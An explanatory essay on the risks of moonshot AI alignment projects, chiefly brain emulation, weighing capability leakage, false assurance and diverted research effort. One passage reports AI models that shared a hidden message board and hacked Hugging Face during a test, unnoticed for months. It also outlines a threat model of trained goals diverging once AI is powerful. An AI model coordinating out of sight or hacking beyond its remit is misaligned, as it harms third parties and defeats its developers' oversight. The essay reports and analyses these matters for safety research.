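# Downside Risks of Long-Shot AI Alignment Projects

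## What a moonshot alignment bet is and how it can do harm

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers, or humanity, intend. It is separate from capabilities, which are what the system can do. A program can be extremely good at reaching goals and still have the wrong ones. Most alignment researchers do incremental work. They improve, test and monitor the kinds of AI systems companies are building now, for example by training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests or by measuring how often it deceives its testers.

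A moonshot alignment bet is a project that is unlikely to succeed fully but would greatly reduce the risk from AI if it did. One example is whole brain emulation, in which researchers would reproduce a particular person's brain in software closely enough that the program thinks and acts as that person would over long periods. This would give them a powerful artificial mind that starts out with human motives. Another is provable safety, in which engineers would specify exactly what an AI system must never do and then prove mathematically that it never will. A third is human intelligence amplification, which would make living people or future children substantially more intelligent, in the hope that some of them could solve an alignment problem that defeats today's researchers.

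Most people who back moonshot alignment projects think incremental work will fail. Critics worry more about what happens if a project partly succeeds than about its low chance of success.

### Why some researchers expect incremental work to fail

*The Problem* gives the full pessimistic case about superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity. It is an introduction for general readers by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied alignment for two decades. MIRI expects superintelligence to follow quickly once developers reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks.

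Engineers build a modern AI system by choosing a training procedure that adjusts a large neural network until its outputs score well. They do not write goals into the network, and nobody can tell by inspecting it what goals it has. Networks with many different goals could score well. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected people for reproductive success and left them with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste tracked good nutrition until people invented junk food. A trained AI might likewise pursue a stand-in for what its developers wanted, and the difference might only show once the AI was powerful enough to act on it.

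Engineers usually deal with unexpected problems by failing, learning and trying again. MIRI's researchers think this will not work for superintelligence, because many important problems do not appear in weaker systems, and the first serious failure could leave no chance to try again. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if there is no aggressive policy response.

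Few people who take the risk seriously go that high. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer whom MIRI quotes in support, has at different times put the risk at 10% within twenty years and at more than 50%. Drake Thomas, who works at the AI company Anthropic, gave roughly 40% for an outcome about as bad as extinction, in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026). Much of the disagreement is about whether weaker systems give useful warning, and an incident Mowshowitz describes offers evidence for both sides. For months, OpenAI trained models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and it found out only after its models had hacked another firm, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. The incident shows that present systems misbehave in ways researchers can study, which is what incremental work needs, but also that the developer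 was slow to notice.

Someone who accepts the pessimistic estimate has a reason to gamble. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to a gloomy essay by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, borrows its advice from card games, where an "out" is a card that would still win an otherwise lost hand. A player who is losing should play as if that card were coming. The out that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares favour is making humans smarter. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that alignment looks solvable in principle but is beyond the people now working on it, and that any AI able to solve it would already be smart enough to be dangerous. They add that amplified researchers would need years or decades, so governments must first halt the race to superintelligence. A long shot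 that is sensible under a halt may be a poor bet while the race goes on, because a halt also removes most of the people who could misuse the project's results.

### Four routes to harm

Some failed projects only lose their funders' money, but others produce something that AI developers can use. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the standard example: the scans needed to emulate a brain might teach neuroscientists enough to build neuromorphic AI, which uses principles taken from the brain without copying any person's mind or values. The emulation project must get nearly everything right before it has a trustworthy person in software, whereas an AI company may profit from a single good idea about how neurons learn. Ordinary safety research carries some of this risk too, and *Safety and General Capabilities*, a chapter in the textbook AI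 Safety Book, warns researchers to watch for it.

A project can also do harm by persuading people that a system is safe when it is not. Suppose a company proves that its AI will never break a certain rule, but the rule doesn't cover the thing that goes wrong. If regulators would otherwise have delayed the release, the proof has made matters worse, even though every line of it is correct. Honest researchers can cause this as easily as careless ones. Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's alignment researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were close to making gold. They write that when people at the present level of skill believe they have a solution, their belief isn't much evidence that they do. The comparison applies to their opponents' incremental methods as well as to any long shot. A false belief in a system's safety does harm only if somebody acts on it, so the damage depends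 on how much caution people give up because of it.

Amplifying human intelligence, by contrast, could do harm by succeeding, because smarter people would work on AI as well as on alignment. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) reports hearing this objection from several people after starting work on amplification, but still thinks the technology is good on balance. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, tsvibt assumes general access, judging it largely unworkable and ethically fraught to offer the technology only to people who will use it well. Both AI builders and safety researchers would then benefit, and the outcome would depend on which group gained more.

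Finally, a long shot may take people from work that would have been enough to solve the problem. Alignment researchers are scarce. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the safety team made up less than 5% of the staff at each of five giant AI companies, and less than 1% at one of them. How much is lost varies a good deal between projects. A neuroscientist who joins an emulation project would probably never have tested chatbots, while a machine learning researcher who leaves a safety team to join one might have stayed. The loss also depends on how good the abandoned work was. A moonshot's defenders will usually reply that incremental research is certain to fail, so diverting people from it loses almost nothing.

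### A simple ledger

These considerations fit into one line of arithmetic:

net effect = (chance of full success × risk removed) − (chance of a harmful partial result × risk added) − cost of diverted effort

Risk here means the probability of an AI catastrophe, in percentage points. "Harmful partial result" covers leaked knowledge and false assurance. If a project succeeds but also does harm, as might happen with amplification, that harm goes in the first bracket, where it reduces the amount of risk removed.

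Suppose a project has a 1% chance of full success, which would cut the risk of catastrophe by 40 percentage points, for an average reduction of 0.4 points. It also has a 20% chance of a partial result that adds 3 points of risk, for an average increase of 0.6. On balance, the project raises expected risk by 0.2 points, not counting the effort it diverts. All these numbers, and the variations in the table, are invented.

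| Invented case | Average gain | Average loss | Net, before diversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The project as described | 1% × 40 = 0.4 | 20% × 3 = 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Full success twice as likely | 2% × 40 = 0.8 | 20% × 3 = 0.6 | +0.2 |
| Others would soon have found the partial result | 1% × 40 = 0.4 | 20% × 0.5 = 0.1 | +0.3 |

The break-even chance of success in the original case is 1.5%. Nobody can tell in advance whether a project has a 1% or a 1.5% chance of success, so the ledger alone will rarely be enough to decide whether a bet like this one is worth making, though it does show which guesses the answer depends on.

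Much of the disagreement between pessimists and optimists over moonshots comes from their different estimates of the starting risk of catastrophe. If that risk is already 90%, a success can lower it by as much as 90 percentage points, and a blunder can raise it by at most 10. If the starting risk is 10%, a success can lower it by at most 10 points, and a blunder can raise it by as much as 90. In that case, a 1% chance of complete success reduces the expected risk by at most 0.1 points.

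### What would have happened anyway

The last row of the table depends on the counterfactual effect, the difference a project makes compared with what would have happened without it. If an emulation project publishes a learning rule that an AI company would have found six months later, it speeds up the rule's discovery by six months. If nobody else was close to finding the rule, the project could speed up its discovery by years.

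It is reasonable to discount the harm of a capabilities advance if others would soon have made it, but this argument is also a convenient excuse. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, criticizes researchers for dismissing concerns about capabilities work in this way. It argues that few researchers work at the cutting edge, so an idea that looks obvious to one of them may go unused for years, and that the small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher makes the same excuse. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a better answer by having the model write out its intermediate steps. Conjecture argued that a small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it spread. A commenter on the post replied that the labs had discussed the idea many times, that it is simply what one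 tries on mathematics problems, and that the delay had almost no effect on the pace of AI. People close to the work could not agree on the counterfactual even afterwards, so estimates made beforehand deserve even less trust.

Conjecture also argued that early advances compound, so that a small push now brings dangerous AI much closer. The critics had the stronger argument on this point. If capabilities grow exponentially, a one-off improvement brings every later milestone forward by the same amount, which is the time the rest of the field would have needed to make that improvement. With capabilities doubling every year, a 5% boost saves about 26 days whether the milestone is two years away or twenty, so compounding doesn't increase the time saved. Compounding could matter under some other pattern of growth, or if an early success attracts investors who would otherwise have stayed away, which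 was part of Conjecture's reply.

Another comment in the same discussion estimated the harm safety research does by speeding up capabilities. The commenter assumed that safety researchers are perhaps 1% to 10% of all AI researchers, and that their work might speed up capabilities a tenth as much as direct capabilities work would. They also assumed that a month's acceleration of capabilities might be ten times as bad as a month's acceleration of safety research is good. Multiplying these figures gives a harm equal to 1% to 10% of the value of the safety work. After further corrections, the commenter's estimate was nearer 1%.

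The middle figure deserves the most scrutiny. The commenter noted that many in the field would put it at one instead of a tenth, and at ten for good alignment work. At ten, the harm equals or exceeds the benefit. A tenth seems fair for routine safety work, but the estimate was not made for moonshots. A project to learn how brains produce intelligence could well speed up capabilities as much as a project designed to do so.

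### Does earlier AI mean more danger?

Leaked results and shared benefits do harm only if powerful AI is more dangerous when it comes sooner, whereas false assurance and diverted effort can do harm either way. The usual reason for thinking that sooner is more dangerous is that alignment research takes time, which extra funding cannot replace. *A note about differential technological development* gives the example of a field that has to rethink its approach three times before researchers can see the problem clearly. Adding researchers, however many, is unlikely to compress that into five years, and the essay says that the field would have only a handful of years, with luck, once early AGI exists.

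Support for slowing AI development has grown in 2026. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, to delay superintelligence until 2040. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, whose signatories include staff at Anthropic, asks for the means to slow development later if necessary. Mowshowitz stresses that it does not call for a pause now.

The main counterargument is that a project that speeds up AI research may make the eventual transition safer by limiting "hardware overhang", the spare computing power available when powerful AI arrives. On this view, if developers reach powerful AI early, the best systems will need a large share of the world's computers just to run, and change will be gradual enough for people to adapt. If they reach it late, after more chips have accumulated, they could run thousands of fast copies at once.

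Yudkowsky and Soares reject the overhang view in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*. They argue that even an AI that took up much of the world's hardware might soon design better algorithms and chips, and that if training needs more computing power than running the finished system, some machines will sit idle as soon as training ends. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* also gives a reason to doubt the overhang view, because it predicts a slower takeoff if full automation of AI research arrives around 2045 than if it arrives sooner.

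A weaker form of the argument is harder to dismiss. A commenter under the Conjecture post suggested that making AI look a year better today might bring powerful AI only half a year closer, because producing chips and training new researchers also take time. Safety work is also worth more when done near the danger than when done now. If a year near the end is worth twice as much as a year now, losing a year now and regaining half a year later comes out even. If it is worth more than that, the acceleration makes the world safer and counts as a benefit rather than an added risk. The commenter thought faster progress had probably been helpful until around the time of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and harmful on balance since, but allowed that even the progress of 2023 might prove beneficial in hindsight.

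Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects to delay on different grounds. About 170,000 people die every day, and a well-aligned superintelligence might cure ageing. If people now alive can expect 40 more years without it and 1,400 with it, launching at once raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. Bostrom accepts that haste adds danger, but when his model lets the risk fall as safety research advances, the best delay is still often a few years at most. The calculation deliberately leaves out future generations, and counting them could favour far longer delays. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's objection is to counting only the chance of catastrophe, which leaves out the people who die during the delay.

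## Brain emulation: partial copies before a faithful one

The main reason to think an upload could be safe is that it would take its goals from a particular person rather than from a training procedure. Someone who loves her children and hates cruelty should still do so as software, without anyone having to define love or cruelty for a machine.

Even a faithful upload is not guaranteed to be safe. 80,000 Hours notes that people can be selfish and cruel, and that a person's motives might not survive the move to a computer. An upload could also damage its values by accident while editing its own mind. Critics who want emulation research to stop tend to think a finished upload would be worth these risks, given how dangerous they expect other AI to be. They object to the partial copies that would come first.

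Uploads might also make the rest of AI development safer. Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk published by MIRI, imagines one developer reaching emulation four years ahead of its rivals. If its uploads think a thousand times faster than people, they have four thousand years to design safety measures. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, gives figures that imply a much smaller benefit. Each upload would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 powerful AI chips (H100s), cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at no more than about five times human speed. The four-year lead would then give the uploads at most about twenty years, and running ten of them around the clock would cost roughly $2 billion to $7 billion a year.

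### What an emulation has to reproduce

Imitating a person's behaviour isn't enough to emulate their brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) explains why with the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one, because a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none. To keep a person's values in situations nobody has recorded, the software has to work the way the brain works, which requires a scan of that person's brain and a set of rules for how neurons behave and change.

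To scan a dead brain, technicians preserve it with chemicals, cut it into very thin slices or swell it in a gel, and photograph it in enough detail to see synapses, the junctions between neurons. Software then traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes. Figures from Zanichelli and colleagues show that researchers have finished this only for very small brains.

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) | Wiring map |
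| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm | about 300 | 0.002 | complete, in about ten datasets |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | 0.08 | whole brains scanned, proofreading under way |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | 0.04 | complete |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 | 1 mm³ of visual cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million | about 1 mm³ of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain |

The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original roundworm project to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 a neuron, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a larval fish. Most of the money goes on proofreading. Max Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that correcting the tracing by hand would add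 $7–21 billion. AI is quickly getting better at proofreading, so it may soon stop being the obstacle, but the brain would still have to be physically scanned. The 2026 memo's estimate for scanning a human brain is around $4 billion, using the gel method with faster microscopes than anyone has yet combined with it.

A wiring map does not show when a neuron fires or how strongly it affects its neighbours. Researchers learn that by recording living brains. The most complete simultaneous recordings of any animal so far cover about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and about half the neurons in the roundworm. The usual optical method often takes only 1 to 30 readings a second, too slow to follow individual signals. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording to lag behind mapping in larger brains for the foreseeable future, so they want methods for inferring how a neuron behaves from its structure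 and chemistry.

Learning is harder still. Neuroscientists have had good equations for decades for how signals pass through neurons in milliseconds, but connections also strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and the brain grows and prunes them over days and weeks. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* treats these slower changes as the critical uncertainty. To measure them, researchers would have to follow individual synapses in an intact brain for days, but methods with enough resolution to show a whole network of synapses destroy the tissue. One alternative is to grow neurons in dishes and read out their state at set times. The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many an emulation would need.

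Most existing brain models leave out learning. An emulation with frozen connections might behave like its original for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form a memory or spend an afternoon working on a problem. Slightly wrong learning rules could be worse than none, because the emulation might resemble the original at first and then drift, much as a person's character can change under long-term medication. Fast signalling seems fairly robust, since patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak. Learning is more delicate. Some antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and benzodiazepines impair memory formation.

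Zanichelli and colleagues propose defining success as a "minimal brain emulation". It must include nearly all the neurons, an accurate wiring map, different cell types and activity at the speed of neuronal firing, but it does not have to be able to learn. A team could therefore meet this standard, and announce a human emulation, years before anyone had an upload fit to do alignment research.

Schons guesses that the first human emulation will arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, provided researchers first succeed with a much smaller brain. He says he could easily be wrong by another 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation?* also puts it a few decades away. The 2026 memo interprets Schons's forecast as describing a frozen, generic brain, and predicts AGI within twenty years and probably within five to ten. If these forecasts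 are right, an upload will come before AGI only if something delays AGI.

### Why neuromorphic AI might come first

People who worry about AI have long wanted whole brain emulation but hesitated to work on it. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reported an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, where the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. Participants at a workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit discussed whether to speed up emulation and tentatively decided against it.

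The participants put the chance of a good outcome at only about 14% if AI built from scratch came first. But they expected neuromorphic AI to arrive before emulation, and thought that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner. The organisers acknowledged many shortcomings in how they had collected these opinions, so the figure is best read as a sign of the group's mood. Yudkowsky similarly says that everyone at the workshops wished uploads could come first, but nobody could see how to get them without first getting brain-inspired AI that had neither a human upbringing nor human emotions.

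Emulation needs better computers, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and Salamon had pointed out in her talk that progress in any of these also speeds up brain-like AI. The important question is which of the two it speeds up more, and she said she was least certain about this part of the case.

Knowing how neurons work might not help much with building AI, since engineers understood transistors for decades before they could build much of an AI out of them. But neurons evolved to produce intelligence, and a working brain shows how to put them together. Some parts of the brain are also simpler than the whole, so researchers should be able to copy those parts earlier. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, from Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation, gives the opposing view. It reports that Anders Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene discussed the problem and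 concluded that emulation research need not help AI researchers much, because copying a brain does not necessarily require understanding its algorithms. Much of the later argument is about whether that is true.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) adds that uploads may be less intelligent than other forms of AI, so somebody may build those too, and humanity would then have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. 80,000 Hours, which adapts his analysis, also reports his view that neuromorphic AI is less safe than other kinds.

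Some invented numbers show how these considerations interact. Suppose AI built from scratch carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. Uploads carry a 10% risk, but if all goes well they reduce the risk of the later transition to AI to 20%. Together the two transitions carry a 28% risk, which is slightly better. Now suppose that a push for uploads might produce neuromorphic AI instead, with a risk of 40%. The push does harm on balance if the chance of producing neuromorphic AI is more than one in six, and the 2011 participants thought that outcome likely. If uploads were so good at alignment that they cut the later risk to 5%, the push would be worthwhile as long as the chance of neuromorphic AI was below about 60%. Supporting emulation therefore requires either great confidence in what uploads would achieve or a reason to think that neuromorphic AI will not come first.

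Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) were more favourable to emulation. They argued the danger depends largely on the order of research advances. Applying the hardware overhang argument to uploads, they concluded that emulation may be safer if it arrives early, while computers are still slow. They also suggested, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. They thought openness would make emulation safer if the computers running it can be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if they cannot. They tentatively recommended open research and open-source software.

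That recommendation assumes that computers are secure, which is harder to defend since the break-in at Hugging Face. Openness also looks much worse to anyone whose main fear is that AI companies will use the early results, because that danger begins well before there is an upload to steal.

### The case that emulation research is harmful by default

Critics have since turned the worry about neuromorphic AI into a general argument against trying to emulate human brains. It has five steps.

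1. Human intelligence depends on many parts of the brain and many processes within it, including cell types, circuits, chemical signals and learning rules that work over anything from milliseconds to days.
2. Some of these are much harder to observe than others, so researchers will learn to reproduce them gradually and unevenly.
3. Long before researchers can reproduce a whole person, they will therefore be able to reproduce some of what makes people capable. This is partial brain emulation.
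4. AI companies can add these pieces to their own systems, and they do not need the result to resemble anyone.
5. Human values probably depend on getting almost everything right, so a partial copy can supply capability without the values that made an upload attractive.

If all five steps hold, an emulation project does harm from its first serious results until it has very nearly succeeded. The critics suggest that solving anything between 5% and 95% of the problems would be quite bad, though the percentages are only illustrative. This is a problem for anyone deciding whether to fund such a project, because most ambitious projects that make progress and then stall will stall somewhere in the middle.

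A partial brain emulation could be as small as an accurate long-term model of a single neuron, and it doesn't have to think or speak. Such a model would count because a neuron's way of learning might be useful in a machine. Knowing how to build the model would also count. This makes the third step easier to accept than it first appears, because a team that can copy an entire human cortex could already have copied a small piece of one.

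The critics' best support for the fourth step comes from the case for uploads. Using an upload to rescue humanity from AI makes sense only if a human mind can do something important that existing AI systems cannot. A project close to success must therefore have given a computer a valuable ability that AI companies did not yet have. The companies have the staff and the machines to find a use for that ability, and at least one company, Flourish, is already studying the brain to build AI.

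History neither confirms nor refutes this. The critics doubt that many ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, which they attribute to neuroscience not yet being advanced enough to offer much worth using. That could be true, but it leaves the central prediction without a past example. The evidence about drugs and learning supports the fifth step somewhat better, since fairly small chemical changes can alter how a person handles emotion without impairing their ability to think.

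One practical reply from defenders of emulation is that a sensible project would begin with flies, then mice, then small primates. An emulated mouse would not be able to take over the world, and researchers could check its behaviour against real mice before going further. These checks would help a careful team avoid running a faulty human upload. But they would not stop another group from enlarging the emulated mouse cortex many times over and training it as an AI system, which is the danger that worries critics.

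The other reply is that AI companies are advancing so fast without brain research that a few leaked results will hardly matter. This has become more persuasive as AI has improved, but it also weakens the case for emulation, because an upload can add less as other AI gets better. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for cognitive work. If so, we should expect less harm from a failed emulation project as well as less benefit from a successful one.

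Some funders are deliberately paying for partial results. Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) presented faster progress on emulation and brain–computer interfaces as a way to have human-aligned software in the world when AGI arrives. By the time of *Foresight's 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* (2025), the organisation was giving $5 million a year to neurotechnology for safe AI. It was also running a $1 million prize to speed up "lo-fi emulations", the low-fidelity kind that the critics fear most.

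### Secrecy, blind copying and machine learning

A project might avoid this outcome by doing all its work in one sealed laboratory and publishing nothing until it had a faithful upload. MIRI once kept much of its research private for a related reason, but emulation would be far harder to hide. The 2026 memo estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would occupy 1,500 to 4,000 people at the peak, including those building the microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide now work directly on emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even counting neighbouring fields. A sealed project would have to hire much of the field and keep its members quiet for decades. Some would leave, and merely knowing that a method works can save a rival years of doubt. Secrecy might hold for the last year or two of a project whose methods were already public, but most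 of the harm would be done by then.

A second possibility is to copy the brain without understanding it. With a hypothetical scanner that recorded every atom and a computer large enough to simulate them all, a team could run a brain without learning anything about how it worked. If the attempt failed, the team could delete the data and stop. The critics mostly assert that this would never work in practice, and they need to support that claim better.

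Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for what it can teach about safe AGI, points out in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) that a wiring map omits a great deal, such as chemical signals that spread outside synapses and information that cells may store in the activity of their genes. Nobody could measure and simulate all of it, so a team has to decide which details matter, and it can only do so by understanding what they are for. According to Byrnes, even the fastest modern computer cannot run the 1972 video game Pong at normal speed by simulating the individual transistors of the original hardware, but somebody who understands the game's logic can reproduce it on almost any machine. This suggests that a team trying to copy a brain without understanding it would soon be tempted to look for shortcuts, and each shortcut would be a piece of understanding that AI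 companies could use, though it doesn't prove that such copying is impossible.

A more modest version of blind copying would reproduce the brain's fast electrical activity but not its learning rules. This would be safer if the learning rules are the dangerous part. However, the copy would last for perhaps thirty seconds or a minute before its lack of learning began to show, and the critics doubt that it would be more useful than a modern language model. Some defenders hope to organise many short-lived copies into a team, with each copy handing parts of its problem to others. One of them gave a better than 20% chance that copies lasting six months could save the world within five years if someone arranged them well. The critics found that believable, but thought that such a copy would be about as hard to make as a complete upload. They were sceptical about copies lasting half an hour and thought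 that five or ten hours might conceivably be enough. Both sides are guessing, but their estimates suggest that a copy becomes useful for alignment at roughly the point where it must start to learn.

Machine learning offers a third way out, the one researchers are most likely to take. Where they cannot measure how part of the brain works, they could train an artificial replacement until the whole system behaves correctly. The plan in the 2025 report takes a step in this direction. It would use small animals, in which both structure and function can be measured, to learn how one predicts the other, and then apply the result to mammals. In favourable cases, this stays close to biology. For instance, experiments on mouse cortex showed that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength.

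However, the link between size and strength is only one relationship, and many of the slower processes have no such marker. If researchers fill those gaps by training, they will keep whatever works, and there are many more ways to work well than to work as one particular person does. The emulation might pass every short test and then become less human as its artificial learning rules reshape it. The project would also have shown AI companies how to train an incomplete brain model into something more capable. I think this is the critics' strongest answer, because using training to make emulation affordable also removes the reason to trust it.

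### Byrnes's case for mapping the brain's drives

Byrnes agrees that an organisation trying to create true human uploads would produce dangerous results along the way. But he disagrees about connectomics, because he thinks better wiring maps would help alignment more than capabilities, even if nobody ever uses them to make an upload.

He bases this on a theory of how the brain divides its work. In this theory, the cortex, striatum and cerebellum run large-scale learning algorithms and have few fixed aims. The hypothalamus and brainstem supply many of the drives that the rest of the brain learns to satisfy, including hunger and, he believes, the social instincts behind compassion. In AI terms, the cortex is part of a system that learns from rewards, and the hypothalamus and brainstem help calculate those rewards.

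Byrnes wants scientists to understand the drives long before they understand the learning algorithms. If they understand the learning algorithms first, people will be experimenting with algorithms capable of AGI, and even those who want their systems to care about others won't know how to make them do so. He thinks neuroscience is currently heading the wrong way, because nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex and other learning systems, and are interested in the hypothalamus and brainstem only where these connect to those systems.

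Byrnes thinks a wiring map of the whole brain would not help capabilities as much, even though it would include the cortex, for two reasons. First, a map shows the connections that a brain has after years of experience. Like the trained parameters of an AI system, these give only indirect evidence about the procedure that produced them. Second, the cortex is fairly uniform, so a small sample reveals much of what a complete map would. Scientists have already published a detailed map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, atlases showing which genes cortical cells use, and a vast number of papers on the structure of the cortex. Byrnes thinks that most of the cortical data the critics fear is already public.

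The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, each with its own job. Byrnes estimates that researchers carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, the work would take centuries. A wiring map could help scientists decide which groups to study first, though it would not identify the cells responsible for compassion. Byrnes would especially like a human map, since human social drives may differ even from a chimpanzee's.

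Marblestone and Payne make a similar case for funding in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They write that the fragments of cortex mapped so far omit the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality. They contrast the guidance those structures might provide with current language model training, in which developers reward outputs that people rate highly and leave the system's internal drives largely unexamined.

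The critics are less sure here than elsewhere. They argue against Byrnes that if a map doesn't help people make a powerful upload, it has little value for emulation, and if it does, it should also help them make powerful partial copies. This argument is weaker than it looks, because much of what a complete map would add is specific to one individual, such as the connections that hold that person's memories, which an upload of the person needs but an AI company doesn't. Byrnes also wants the map mainly for studying drives, so its value to him doesn't depend on anyone completing an upload.

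Byrnes's positive case is less secure. No one has yet extracted a social instinct from a brain's wiring map and built it into an AI system. Even if scientists worked out how the brain rewards kindness, the same reward might produce different behaviour in a machine with a different body and upbringing and the ability to rewrite itself. The critics suspect that research on drives is safe to publish partly because it avoids the hardest questions about minds that can change their own goals. Byrnes thinks they ask too much. Every generation hands power to successors whose decisions it cannot predict, and he would count an AGI with a similarly decent disposition as a success.

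### Would AGI builders need the result anyway?

To judge whether a discovery that alignment requires is worth publishing, Byrnes asks whether building AGI requires it too. Researchers often forget this question and publish simply because alignment requires the discovery. If AGI also requires it, somebody will have to make it before AGI arrives whatever alignment researchers do, and publishing early only shortens the time available. If AGI builders can do without it, they may never bother to find it, so alignment researchers have to do the work themselves.

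In Byrnes's field, reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying to increase a reward. Most researchers study how to make the system better at getting rewards, and very few study which rewards would make it behave well. Byrnes works on the second question because builders can reach AGI without answering it. The same reasoning favours studying the circuits behind innate drives rather than the cortex's learning algorithm.

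The most obvious gap in present brain models is learning over hours and days. A faithful upload needs it, but anyone building a brain-like AGI would want it too, so modeling it does poorly on the test. Scanning technology does better, at least when researchers use it on the hypothalamus.

However, a result can be unnecessary for AGI and still bring it closer, which this test misses. Companies building language models may never need to know how the cortex learns, but they would surely use that knowledge if it let them train better systems on less data. Byrnes accounts for this by adding that a good topic should also be of little help to AGI builders, but that is much harder to judge than whether they need it.

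The critics don't trust anyone to judge whether a project's safety benefits outweigh the harm of speeding up AGI. Safety researchers have claimed before to be trading a small acceleration for a larger gain in safety, and the critics think the results were usually bad and that funders could not pick out the exceptions in advance. They compare funding such projects to shopping at a used-car lot: there is probably a good deal somewhere, but a buyer who cannot tell which car it is should shop elsewhere. Byrnes agrees that such claims deserve suspicion, but he thinks rejecting them all is like ignoring every warning of disaster because earlier prophets were wrong. He says speeding up AGI should count heavily against a project without automatically ruling it out.

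### Delaying AGI or solving alignment

Both sides want AGI to come later and want somebody to solve alignment, but they differ over how much delay they would give up for progress on alignment. The critics think that a treaty, professional norms and public disapproval could together postpone AGI for a long time, and that current researchers have very little chance of solving alignment. In one illustration, which they admit may be a caricature, they say that cutting a 30-year pause to 28 years would not be worth an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within a decade. Many of them would rather use the time to make people more intelligent.

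Byrnes doubts that any pause could stop the research that worries him, because it would have to cover small theoretical projects all over the world. Governments do not even stop basic research that might make uranium enrichment cheaper. If AGI can't be delayed forever, someone must eventually align it, and the slowest research has to start early. Work begun now might produce a basic human wiring map by 2040 or 2050, and scientists would then need years to make sense of it. More intelligent researchers, if they ever arrive, would also want the data, he adds.

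*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* finds that most of the value of emulation lies in scenarios where a global moratorium gives the technology time to mature and uploads then greatly reduce the risk from AI. Without a moratorium, an upload would probably arrive too late to help, and partial results would add little to what AI companies were already doing. Under a moratorium, uploads and partial results would both matter much more. AI companies would be short of new ideas, and a legal, well-funded programme to discover how brains produce intelligence could give them an idea that made the moratorium impossible to maintain.

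## Flourish: mapping brains in order to build AI

Critics of emulation research predict that AI companies would use a half-finished emulation. Flourish has already raised $500 million to do something similar with its own data. It came out of stealth in June 2026, valued at $2.5 billion. It is a commercial project to build AI that uses less power and keeps learning, not a moonshot alignment bet, and it doesn't propose to copy anybody's values.

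### The search for a "core algorithm"

Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon founded Flourish in 2025. Reardon had helped create Internet Explorer at Microsoft and co-founded CTRL-labs, which Meta bought in 2019. Meta's wristband for controlling smart glasses uses CTRL-labs' technology. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in April that Google Ventures and Lux Capital, where Reardon is a venture partner, had agreed to be major investors. *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026), citing Wired, reports that about a fifth of the round came from Bezos.

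The company calls its planned system Cortex AI. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) describes the plan as mapping real neurons and their connections, finding the "core algorithm" that makes brains efficient, and reproducing it in silicon. Flourish is setting up its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes. The laboratory will study cortical columns, among other things. These are groups of neurons that many neuroscientists think play a key part in processing information.

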